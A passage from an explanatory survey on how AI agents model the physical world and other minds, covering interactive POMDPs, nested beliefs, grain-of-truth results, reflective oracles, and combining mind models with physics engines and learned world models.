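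*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions do change the world, and relates its result to inverse planning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse planning is used to infer the goal from the policy and the world model. The new result shows how to derive the world model from the policy and the goal, for agents that can pursue many different goals on request.

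The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a drawer opens on only some pulls. The experimenter lets the agent choose between the goal that the drawer opens on at most $k$ of the next $n$ pulls and the goal that it opens on more than $k$. A capable agent will choose whichever is more likely. As $k$ increases, the agent switches from the second goal to the first. The value of $k$ at which it switches, divided by $n$, is close to the probability that the drawer opens on a given pull.

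The original proof covered only agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Here $\delta$ must be less than one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always achieve half of the best possible probability, and we would learn nothing from its choices. If the drawer opens half the time and $n$ is 100, the estimate is within about 8 percentage points of the truth for $\delta = 0.1$ and within about 12 for $\delta = 0.4$.

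The result for agents that can't see everything is weaker than it sounds. It holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. An agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has, so to choose well between two of them, it must already know the probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could do perfectly well without knowing the underlying world. People's goals are often about the world itself, as when Ann wants the snack and not just the sight of it. But she learns how her kitchen works from what she sees, and the theorem doesn't explain how she could learn about parts of it that never affect what she sees.

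These methods also require the agent to make a very large number of choices. An experimenter can offer thousands of bets to a piece of software, but Ann would give up after a few. The methods are therefore much more promising for inferring what another AI system has learned than for inferring what a person believes.

Real agents are also better at some things than others, but the theorems require good performance on every goal up to a given complexity. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) relaxes this requirement by considering each transition separately, where a transition is one action in one state with one possible result. If an agent does well on the goals that depend on a particular transition, an experimenter can recover that part of its model, however badly the agent does elsewhere. Ann deals with the sloping shelf every day, so her choices could reveal fairly accurately how often the snack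 slides off it, but they would be a poor guide to what happens when someone resets the fuse box.

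## Agents that model other agents, including the modeller

Suppose the household robot puts food back where it belongs, and Ann knows this. She sees Bob move the snack from its usual place in the left-hand cupboard to the right-hand one, then goes out. When she comes back hungry, she may still open the left-hand cupboard, because she expects the robot to have put the snack back. To predict this, the robot needs to know what Ann believes about the robot. It also needs to know this to decide where to put the snack, because it is trying to have the snack where she will look, and she will look where she expects the robot to have put it.

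A belief about another agent's beliefs is a *nested belief*. The planners and inference methods described so far mostly assume the target ignores the modeller. That assumption works for a student choosing between food trucks, but not for a target who is also trying to predict the modeller.

### The interactive POMDP

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the POMDP to this case. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent that can't observe the whole state keeps a probability for each state it might be in. In an *interactive POMDP*, agent $i$ also keeps probabilities for what the other agent, $j$, is like. Its state space is the product

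$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of $j$. If the snack can be in two places and the robot considers 50 models of Ann, there are 100 combinations. The robot gives a probability to each combination, so it can represent the fact that Ann is more likely to be mistaken if the snack is on the right.

$M_j$ contains two kinds of model. An *intentional* model includes $j$'s beliefs, rewards, available actions, way of perceiving and idea of how the world works. The modeller uses it to predict what $j$ will do by solving $j$'s decision problem as $j$ sees it. A simple model, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call *sub-intentional*, is an input-output rule with no beliefs or goals, for example that $j$ picks every action equally often. The modeller can divide its probability between the two kinds when it is unsure whether $j$ is an agent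 or a device.

After each move, the modeller updates its beliefs in four steps:

1. For each combination of state and model, it works out how likely $j$ was to take each action.
2. It uses the physical model to predict the next state from both agents' actions.
3. It weights each result by the probability of what it has just observed itself.
4. It considers everything $j$ might have observed, and updates $j$'s beliefs as $j$ would in each case.

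With $b$ for the modeller's old belief and $b'$ for its new one,

$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_j} \pi(a_j \mid m)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j \,:\, U(m, a_j, o_j) = m'} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)$$

The last sum is the new part. The modeller doesn't know what $j$ observed, so one model of $j$ can turn into several, each with a different belief.

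### Minds that others can read or edit

In the formula, $T$ and $O_i$ depend only on physical states and actions, not on $j$'s beliefs. Two assumptions make this possible: no agent's action directly changes another agent's model, and no agent directly observes another's model. Bob can therefore change Ann's mind only by changing something she perceives, and the robot can learn about her mind only from what she does.

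The first assumption isn't quite true even of people, since alcohol changes how Ann thinks without giving her any new evidence. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi can handle some of the awkward cases by adding to the physical state. If Bob can switch off the kitchen light, they can include the position of the switch in $S$ and make what Ann sees depend on it.

Both assumptions can fail completely for AI systems. If Bob can open the robot's settings and change its goals, his action alters a model directly, and the transition rule has to become

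$$T(s', m'_j \mid s, m_j, a_i, a_j)$$

If a second robot can read the first one's code or weights, its observations depend on $m_j$ as well as $s$, so $O_i$ has to change too. Either failure can occur without the other, since an agent might have permission to read a file but not to write to it.

A designer could keep the original formulas by treating the file of weights as a physical object and putting it in $S$. The mind model is then a shortcut for predicting what that file will do, just as it is for Ann's brain. A robot that has read another's weights may still need the mind model to infer the other's goals from its behaviour, because a billion weights aren't labelled with beliefs and goals.

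### Two players and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the belief update with a game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. On each turn, a player can open a door or listen. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives a penalty of 100, and listening gives a penalty of 1. A player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

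In the two-player version, each player also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. This signal correctly indicates the other player's action 90% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Neither player's reward depends directly on the other's action, so the other player matters only because they can move the tiger by opening a door.

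Suppose the robot plays with Bob, who plays as if he were alone. Both start with no idea where the tiger is, and the robot knows this about Bob. If Bob assigns probability $p$ to the tiger being on the left, opening the right door has an expected payoff of $10p - 100(1-p)$ for him. This exceeds the $-1$ for listening only if $p$ is above 90%, so he will listen on the first turn. He will then think the tiger is on the left with probability 85% or 15%, depending on which growl he hears.

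The robot also listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creak. It now has four combinations to consider:

| Where the tiger is | Bob's probability that it is on the left | Robot's probability for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 72.25% |
| Left | 15% | 12.75% |
| Right | 85% | 2.25% |
| Right | 15% | 12.75% |

The first row is the 50% prior multiplied by 85% for Bob's growl and 85% for the robot's, then rescaled so that the four rows add up to 100%. The silence adds no evidence, because the robot was already certain that Bob would listen.

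Neither of Bob's possible beliefs is strong enough for him to open a door, so the robot knows that he will listen again and the tiger will stay where it is. If the robot used a simple model in which Bob chooses at random, it would predict a two-thirds chance that he opens a door and moves the tiger, and so would greatly underestimate the value of a second turn of listening.

If the robot hears the same things again, it becomes 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. It also expects Bob to open the right door next with a probability of 70%, because he has probably heard two growls on the left too. Suppose the robot listens a third time and hears a growl on the left and a creak on the right. If it ignored Bob, it would be 99.5% sure of the tiger's position and would value opening the right door at 9.4. When it takes him into account, it values opening that door at about $-6$ and is only 85%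 sure of the tiger's position, because he has probably moved the tiger.

After that creak, the model in which Bob acts at random does almost as well, giving 86%, because the creak is such good evidence of what he did that his reasons hardly matter. Representing his beliefs helps mainly when the robot has to predict his action before hearing it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found the same pattern when they compared their interactive POMDP with a method that treats the other player as noise. The two methods did equally well with one turn left, when nothing the other player did could matter, but the interactive POMDP did better with two turns left.

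### The cost of depth

Bob's model in this game is at level 0, because it contains beliefs about the tiger but none about the robot's mind. The robot is at level 1, with beliefs about the tiger and about level-0 minds. A level-2 robot would consider that Bob may be at level 1 and working out what the robot has heard.

The number of possible beliefs grows very fast with each level. Suppose the robot rounds every probability to the nearest 10%. A level-0 player then has 11 possible beliefs about the tiger. A level-1 belief spreads probability over 22 combinations of tiger position and level-0 belief, so there are about 44 million possible level-1 beliefs. A level-2 belief spreads probability over about 89 million combinations of tiger position and level-1 belief, so there are roughly $10^{73}$ possible level-2 beliefs.

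A workable program therefore considers only a short list of models. A program that considers at most $M$ models at each of $l$ levels has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving a POMDP over a limited number of turns is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of turns, no algorithm can solve every case exactly. Both results also hold for interactive POMDPs with a fixed depth. With unlimited nesting, a program can only approach the best plan.

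*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) avoids part of this computation by representing the modeller's beliefs with a limited number of samples. Each sample contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, which contains further samples for each level below. The modeller then doesn't have to store a probability for every combination of state and model, but it still has to compare the same number of plans, which also grows very quickly with the number of turns.

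Another reason for designers to stop early is that people do. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should choose 33. Someone who expects everyone to reason like that should choose 22, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. The average first guess was about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. The winning number was therefore about 24, so two steps of reasoning did well and unlimited reasoning did badly. In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted a model of this kind to many experimental games and found that an average of about one and a half steps described people's choices well.

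These are games between strangers with little time to learn, and people sometimes reason further with practice. Even so, a robot that predicts people has little need for level-5 reasoning. It should reason one level deeper than the target, and keep several levels in $M_j$ if it doesn't know how deeply the target reasons.

### The grain of truth problem

A robot that reasons to a fixed depth can rule out the truth about Bob, however much computing power it has. A level-1 robot assumes that Bob is at level 0. If Bob is also at level 1, the robot has given the truth a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. A level-2 robot has the same problem if Bob is also at level 2.

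If a modeller's hypotheses include the true description of the other agent, there is a limit to how much worse it can predict than that description. Suppose it gives the true description a prior probability of one in a million. Its overall prediction is a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions, so it gives any series of events at least a millionth of the probability that the true description gives. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of the true description by at most $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats, however long it watches, whereas with a prior of zero there is no such limit.

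Game theorists call this positive probability a *grain of truth*. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth, and who act optimally on those beliefs in a game that repeats forever, end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is hard to find a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in that set.

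*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This is one of the strategies they consider, so both players have a grain of truth.

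This no longer holds once the list includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response can now be to defect and later return to cooperation, and no strategy on the list does exactly that.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing strategy can leave another one missing. Once the first player considers the extra strategy, its best response may change. The second player's list may not include this new response, and adding it can change the second player's best response in turn. The list therefore has to be large enough from the start to contain the best responses of players who use it.

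Even AIXI fails this test. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and no program can compute AIXI's own behaviour, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside the first one's hypotheses.

### Reflective oracles

If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley would expect him to think.

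Leike and colleagues avoid the loop with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that every program can consult. A program sends it a question of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?" The program $T$ may itself consult the oracle. If the true probability is above $p$, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below $p$, the oracle must answer no. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. (For programs that might never finish, the rules give the oracle some further freedom.)

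The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

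An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If their expected values, $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, lie between 0 and 1, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. The answer is yes if $\alpha$ is better and no if $\beta$ is better. If they are equally good, the oracle's random answer chooses for the agent. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, this lets both players choose heads half the time, each correctly predicting that the other will do so.

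Leike and colleagues consider the set of all environments that programs with access to such an oracle can produce. They prove that an agent with beliefs over this whole set has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can also carry out. The set therefore already includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind, so each agent assigns some probability to how the others actually behave, which is known as having a grain of truth.

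Mathematicians had proved that several apparently reasonable requirements on a set of strategies can't all hold at once. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the new set avoids one of these results by violating a requirement about randomness, which is that for every strategy that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the random strategy takes fairly often. At each step $t$, one strategy in the new set queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program would do, and does the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the set departs from it at some step. Wyeth and colleagues also give a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the 2016 paper had not stated or proved completely.

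No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. So the result proves that agents of equal power can have consistent beliefs about one another, but it doesn't give a practical way to compute those beliefs.

A grain of truth also isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, each convinced that departing from its own routine would probably lead to zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins a third. The second player could win every round by playing the opposite of the first one's routine, but it never tries this because it thinks the risk is too great.

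Agents that explore more avoid this trap. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, according to their current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, each agent's strategy is very probably close to its best response in the long run, even in an unknown game.

These agents needn't know at the start how many opponents they have, or that they have any. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the agents' hypotheses need not distinguish an opponent from any other part of the environment. So in principle, a joint model of the physical world and other agents can predict agents as sophisticated as itself, as long as its hypotheses are rich enough.

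### Predicting oneself as part of the world

These agents still treat their own decisions as something outside the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues remove that boundary too. Their agent considers whole *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations. After taking action $a$ following a history $h$, it changes the weight of each universe $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule:

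$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's overall prediction, the weighted average over all universes. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent updates only on its observations.

Suppose the household robot meets another robot from the same factory, and each can either share a charger or grab it. If both share, each gets 3. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The household robot is 80% sure that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice. If the other runs a different program, the household robot thinks it is equally likely to share or grab.

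If the robot shares, that is evidence that the other will share too, and the probability that it does is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 90%. Sharing is then worth 2.7. If the robot grabs, the chance that the other shares is only 10%, so grabbing is worth $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1$, or 1.4. The robot therefore shares. An agent that treated its own choice as no evidence about the other's would grab, because grabbing is worth more whatever the other does.

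Philosophers disagree about which robot is right. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the strongest evidence of a good outcome, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. Sharing doesn't cause the other robot to share, so a causal decision theorist would still grab. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions.

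Learning about others from one's own behaviour doesn't depend on that dispute. If the robot notices that it has always swerved right in narrow corridors, it has a reason to expect the same from another robot of its make. Designs that use the modeller's own decision system to predict a target rely on the same similarity, but they usually assume it from the start, whereas here the agent can learn how similar the other is. The agent also doesn't need to be able to read the other's code, which earlier work on cooperation between similar programs often assumed.

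### Separate rules and shared uncertainty

Meulemans and colleagues remove the boundary between the agent and everything else. Ann and the cupboard are both outside the agent, so the researchers' results don't directly settle whether minds need a different kind of model from objects. But the results count against a strict version of the split, in which the modeller learns each part on its own and never lets evidence about one change its beliefs about another.

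Meulemans and colleagues call a prior *decoupled* if the probability of a universe is just the probability of its policy $\pi$ times the probability of its environment $\nu$. They measure departures from this by

$$\log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)} \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description and $c$ is a constant. (The approximation is informal.) If the household robot's program takes a million bits to describe, and the world contains a second robot with the same program, describing the two sides separately takes that million bits twice. Describing them together takes it only once, so a preference for simple hypotheses strongly favours universes in which the two robots are alike. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this similarity can be arbitrarily large under any prior of this type, which means that such a prior is never decoupled.

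A less strict separation is still possible. Meulemans and colleagues note that the coupling is in the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in, and that each universe still consists of a policy interacting with an environment. A designer can separate minds from physics in the same way, by giving each hypothesis its own separate $T$, $O$, $U$ and $\pi$ while the modeller's uncertainty covers all of them jointly. If the robot discovers that its own camera misjudges distances in dim light, it should revise the perception function it uses for the other robot, which probably has the same camera, and leave its physical model of the corridor unchanged.

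Learning the parts of each hypothesis separately would lose this. Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample in which splitting each universe into a policy and an environment, then averaging the environments separately, changes the predictions. A separate environment model can always be built to match the coupled agent's predictions by treating them as a single known environment. But that model leaves no uncertainty about which universe the agent is in, so it can't guide the kind of exploration that Thompson sampling relies on.

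How much this matters depends on who the target is. The household robot can learn little about Ann's behaviour from its own. In a warehouse where every robot runs a copy of the same program, the shared causes may be the most useful thing each robot knows about the others.

The theory describes ideal agents, but Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on recordings of agents predicting one another is a rough practical counterpart. The network predicts without simulating an endless chain of minds. When its prediction is uncertain, it can also reason explicitly through a few levels of "she thinks that I think". The extra computation adds no information about the other agent, but it can bring an imperfect prediction closer to what the network's existing evidence supports.

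## Connecting the mind model to the physical model

The household robot can't use its mind model of Ann or its physical model of the kitchen to predict much until the two exchange information. Suppose Ann might climb on a wobbly chair to reach a jar. To predict whether she will, and what happens if she does, the robot has to pass three things between the models:

- **What Ann can see** goes from the physical model to the mind model. The physical model has the positions of her eyes, the jar and the cupboard door, so it can check whether anything opaque lies between her and the jar.
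- **What each action would cost and achieve** also goes from the physical model to the mind model. Climbing takes some effort, usually gets her the jar and occasionally ends in a fall.
- **The action she chooses** goes from the mind model to the physical model, which works out what happens next.

Ann chooses by what she expects to happen, so the robot can easily get the effort and results that guide her choice wrong. If she wrongly thinks the chair is sturdy, the robot has to run its physical model on an imaginary kitchen with a sturdy chair to predict her choice, and then on the real kitchen to predict her fall. The physical model therefore has to accept any state the mind model gives it, including a false one. It also has to run once for each action in each state that Ann thinks possible. If she is choosing among five actions and considers four states possible, the robot needs 20 runs to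 predict her choice.

Ann's choice may also have to be an input to the perception function, which in the version by Liu and colleagues depends on where she looks. If Ann glances at the chair's loose leg, nothing in the kitchen moves, but she may change her mind about climbing.

### Fodor's objection

What an action would achieve can depend on almost any fact about the world, and this is the basis of a well-known argument that a separate mind model is impossible. The argument comes from Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Applied to judging people, it goes as follows:

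1. A module has only limited access to knowledge held elsewhere. Fodor called this encapsulation and took it to be the essence of a module.
2. Working out what someone believes or will do can require any piece of knowledge at all.
3. So there can be no module for judging people.

Fodor made the second claim about forming beliefs in general, writing that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". In 2000, the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny applied it to beliefs about people, using detective stories as an example. A detective may realise from a fact about tides or train timetables that a witness is lying, and no one could have listed in advance all the facts that might matter.

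Chandra and colleagues take their answer from Peter Carruthers, who pointed out in 2006 that "limited access" can mean two things. A module might be able to use only a fixed set of outside facts, or it might be able to use any small set but never everything at once. The detective story rules out only the first kind of module. The second kind still saves computation because it works with a little information at a time. Carruthers added that most detective work consists of physical enquiries, such as examining footprints and fingerprints. Other systems can do that work and pass on the results.

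This reply shows that a module for judging people is possible, but something outside the module still has to find the few relevant facts. If Ann never touches the jar on the top shelf because it was her grandmother's, the robot has to retrieve that fact from everything else it knows about her. The retrieval process needs very broad access, so Fodor's difficulty partly remains.

### Inferring a hidden wall

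Chandra and colleagues give the most explicit example of two such models working together. They connect memo, their language for writing models of agents, to JAX2d, a physics engine of the kind video games use. Neither memo's compiler nor JAX2d contains code for what the other models.

Chandra and colleagues based the example on a study of infants by Csibra, Bíró, Koós and Gergely (2003). In the animations, a figure jumps on its way to a target, and the ground beneath the jump is hidden. Adults conclude that there is probably a wall there, since otherwise the figure would have taken the easier route along the ground. Csibra and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds make the same inference, based on how long infants looked at different outcomes. Looking times are hard to interpret, and Chandra and colleagues claim only to model what adults conclude.

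The program has five steps:

1. **Simulate.** A function builds a scene in JAX2d with a round body for the agent and, optionally, a fixed wall. It gives the body a single push of a chosen strength and direction, then runs the physics for 100 steps. Some pushes make the body travel along the ground, and others make it jump.
2. **Utility.** Another function runs this simulation and checks where the body ends up. It returns 1 if the body is at the goal and 0 if it isn't, minus the strength of the push.
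3. **Noisy choice.** In memo, the observer starts out thinking that a wall is as likely as not, and that the agent knows whether there is one. The agent picks a push by the softmax rule, using the utilities from step 2.
4. **Observation.** The observer sees which push the agent chose.
5. **Inference.** The program returns the probability that there is a wall, which memo works out by Bayes' rule.

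A small version with only three possible pushes shows how the parts combine. Let $\beta$, which sets how reliably the agent picks the best action, be 5:

| Push | Strength | Utility, no wall | Utility, wall | Chance of choosing it, no wall | Chance of choosing it, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ground | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 87% | 4% |
| Jump | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12% | 84% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 11% |

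The physics engine is needed to compute the utilities, which memo turns into probabilities. Seeing the agent jump raises the probability of a wall from 50% to $0.84/(0.84+0.12)$, or 88%, while seeing it go along the ground lowers the probability to 5%.

The inference depends on both the physical model and the mind model. If bodies in the physics engine could pass through walls, the two utility columns would be identical and we could infer nothing from the jump. We could also infer nothing from it if $\beta$ were 0, because the agent would then choose its pushes at random.

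Chandra and colleagues say the prediction itself is not new. Earlier programs could make similar predictions, but they typically ran to thousands of lines and mixed the physics with the planning. Here, two teams that had never communicated wrote the two parts, and the only link between the parts is a short function that takes a push and a possible wall and returns a number. A developer could replace JAX2d with a better engine by rewriting that function, without changing memo.

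The same construction also applies to a 2017 study by Shari Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke. Infants saw an agent jump a low wall for one target but refuse a medium one, and jump a medium wall for another target but refuse a high one. The infants expected the agent to choose the second target when it could have either, and the program predicts the same choice.

These programs are hand-built demonstrations. In the hidden-wall program, the agent's only action is a single push, and the only uncertain fact is whether there is a wall. The programmer specifies that the agent knows about the wall, so JAX2d does not compute what the agent can see. If the agent had its back to the wall, a programmer would have to notice that it couldn't see the wall and write a different program.

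### Letting a language model choose the facts

In the hidden-wall example, the programmers also decided which facts about the world to include. To automate that step, Chandra and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek v4 the manual for memo and briefly instructed it to choose the programming languages needed for a question and then write the code.

In one question, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit his friend Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. He looks up which one and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model wrote a program that lists nine campuses and scores driving, taking the train and flying for each. Irvine's scores are 4, 2 and −2, and Berkeley's are 1, 0 and 5. A few lines of memo code then specify that Travis knows the campus and chooses how to travel by the softmax rule.

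With $\beta = 1$, someone going to Irvine would fly 0.2% of the time, and someone going to Berkeley 98% of the time. The program's answer for Irvine is about 0.06%. The language model supplied the geography, and memo did the inference. When asked whether Dartmouth or Yale is the quicker drive from Boston, the system wrote ordinary Python without memo, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's mind.

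This is a plausible way to find the few facts that matter. A language model has the broad knowledge that Fodor thought judging people requires, and it passes only a small part of that knowledge to the mind model. But memo can't correct a bad selection. The question was what Travis thinks, but the program calculates where Rachel studies, on the assumption that he knows. That is harmless here because he looked it up. If he had used an out-of-date directory, the language model would have had to identify that his belief could be false and represent it separately.

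Chandra and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They describe its behaviour on a few questions and report no success rate. The Boston program wouldn't run as printed, because its last line uses undefined variables.

### How learned parts leak

JAX2d's programmers wrote the laws of motion into it, so it couldn't learn anyone's habits. A robot that learns its physical model from recordings of a household could, because people are acting in most of the recordings. Suppose Ann wipes up every spill within a minute. A network that learns to predict the next frame may learn that spills vanish, and would then keep predicting this when she is away. *MultiWorld* (2026), which presents a video model for several agents, describes a related fault in models that take the agents' actions as input, where the agents on screen often move even when the input contains no command.

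Physical facts can also end up in the mind model. Suppose the right-hand cupboard sticks and Ann always has to pull it twice. If the physical model doesn't include the sticking door, the mind model can learn the double pull as one of Ann's habits. The robot will then still expect her to pull twice after Bob has repaired the door, and it won't expect a visitor to pull twice before then.

*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) measured a leak of this kind in systems that learn from videos with no record of anyone's actions. Such a system compresses the change between two frames into a short code meant to represent the agent's action, then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. But nothing restricts the code to actions, so it can store anything that changed. In LAPO, one system of this type, a linear formula applied to the code could recover up to 79%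 of the variance in the pattern of background changes.

LAPO uses a single code for the whole scene. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares it with FLAM, which divides the scene into parts and infers a code for each. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) uses a code for every "particle", a small learned piece of the scene. It also keeps the component that proposes codes separate from the one that predicts motion. This should make it harder for a swaying curtain to affect Ann's code. But an orange rolling off the counter has a code too, so the modeller still has to work out which codes represent choices.

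The modeller's own knowledge can also leak into its model of the target. The smaller version of memo, which lacks "thinks", gives a simple example. In a standard test, a child sees that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. The smaller memo can't express a separate belief for the friend, so the closest program that compiles gives the friend access to the observer's own record of the contents. That program predicts that the friend expects a pencil, which is also what three-year-olds usually say. A learned mind model can make the same mistake if its input is everything the robot knows instead of what Ann has seen.

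### Training the physical model first

A designer can limit some of these leaks by training the physical model first, on scenes without people, and then freezing it so that nothing the robot later learns about Ann can change it. But scenes of an empty kitchen would only show events like things falling and spills spreading, not what happens when a door is pulled. The training data also needs actions that don't follow from anybody's plans, which the robot could supply by pushing and pulling things at random.

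In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) tested how much random actions help when several agents are present. They give the example of a self-driving car whose model learns to treat the movement of the car beside it as the reason to accelerate, when the real reason is the green light. The two events nearly always happen together, so ordinary recordings can't separate them.

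Their remedy rests on a formula for what happens when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after a history $h$, while the other agents take actions $a_{-i}$:

$$P(s' \mid do(a_i), h) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid a_i, a_{-i}, h)\; P(a_{-i} \mid h)$$

The "do" means that something outside the agent's own plans sets the action. The first factor in the sum is the physics, and the second is what the other agents are likely to do. Standard reinforcement learning does the same averaging when it treats other agents as part of the environment. But Ghosh and colleagues learn only the physics and leave the second factor to be filled in later, so a user can put in a new set of agents without retraining.

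To learn the physics factor, the system needs recordings in which the agents' actions vary independently. Each agent therefore acts at random with probability $\sigma$ and otherwise follows its expert policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on three simulated coordination tasks, such as getting past each other in a narrow corridor, and tested them on agents that behaved very differently from the experts. As $\sigma$ rose, prediction error fell by up to two orders of magnitude, whereas more recordings at the same $\sigma$ made little difference.

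Some of the models also had a built-in map of which variables affect which. Across 1,240 trained models, the map didn't help when the agents' surroundings were fully visible. It did help when the surroundings were only partly visible or when the layout changed. Models with a wrong map did worse than models with no map.

However, learning from random actions can require many recordings. According to an error bound that Ghosh and colleagues proved only for small discrete problems, the number needed grows as $\sigma^{-n}$ for $n$ agents. At $\sigma = 0.1$, each extra agent multiplies that number by ten. They also advise against using random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer. The robot can't ask Ann to open doors at random, so in a real home it would have to rely on its own random actions and on the times when people do something unusual.

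Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, tested a physical model that doesn't receive the other agent's actions. They trained two versions of one model on rock-paper-scissors, with the stakes doubled whenever either player chose paper. One version received both players' moves, and the other received only its own player's. Both learned to predict what the players would observe and when the game would end, but the error in predicting rewards fell to zero for the first version and climbed to about 1.0 for the second.

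The second version had no fixed rule to learn. Rock wins 1 against scissors and loses 2 against paper, so its average reward is 1 against someone who always plays scissors and −0.5 against someone who plays scissors and paper equally often. Any average the model learns reflects how the opponent played in the past, and the opponent's play keeps changing. Holeček and Lisý call this "policy-physics entanglement".

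The full system, NashDreamer, learns the rules of a game from both players' moves and observations. A separate component for each player summarises only what that player has seen and done. The player's policy uses only this summary, so it can't use the other player's hidden cards. The game model trains by itself for 1,000 or 2,000 steps, after which the policies also practise in simulated games. The model is frozen during this practice but keeps learning from real games in between.

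In a version of noughts and crosses where the players can't see each other's moves, NashDreamer became as hard to exploit as the same learning method without a world model, using about a quarter as many real moves. But it did worse than that method in Leduc, a simple form of poker, because it never properly learned which cards the players had been dealt. A better-tuned version did about as well as that method does when it also relearns from stored games, but its world model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. These comparisons measure the benefit of a learned simulator, since the baselines had none, and only the rock-paper-scissors experiment tests the effect of separating the mind model from the physical model.

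### Training both together

If the two models train together, each can adapt to the other. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues for training a world model jointly with the system's own policy, because this produces representations that capture both how the world changes and what matters for decisions. For the household robot, a physical model trained alongside a model of Ann might learn to represent whether a door is glass or wood, because that affects where she looks.

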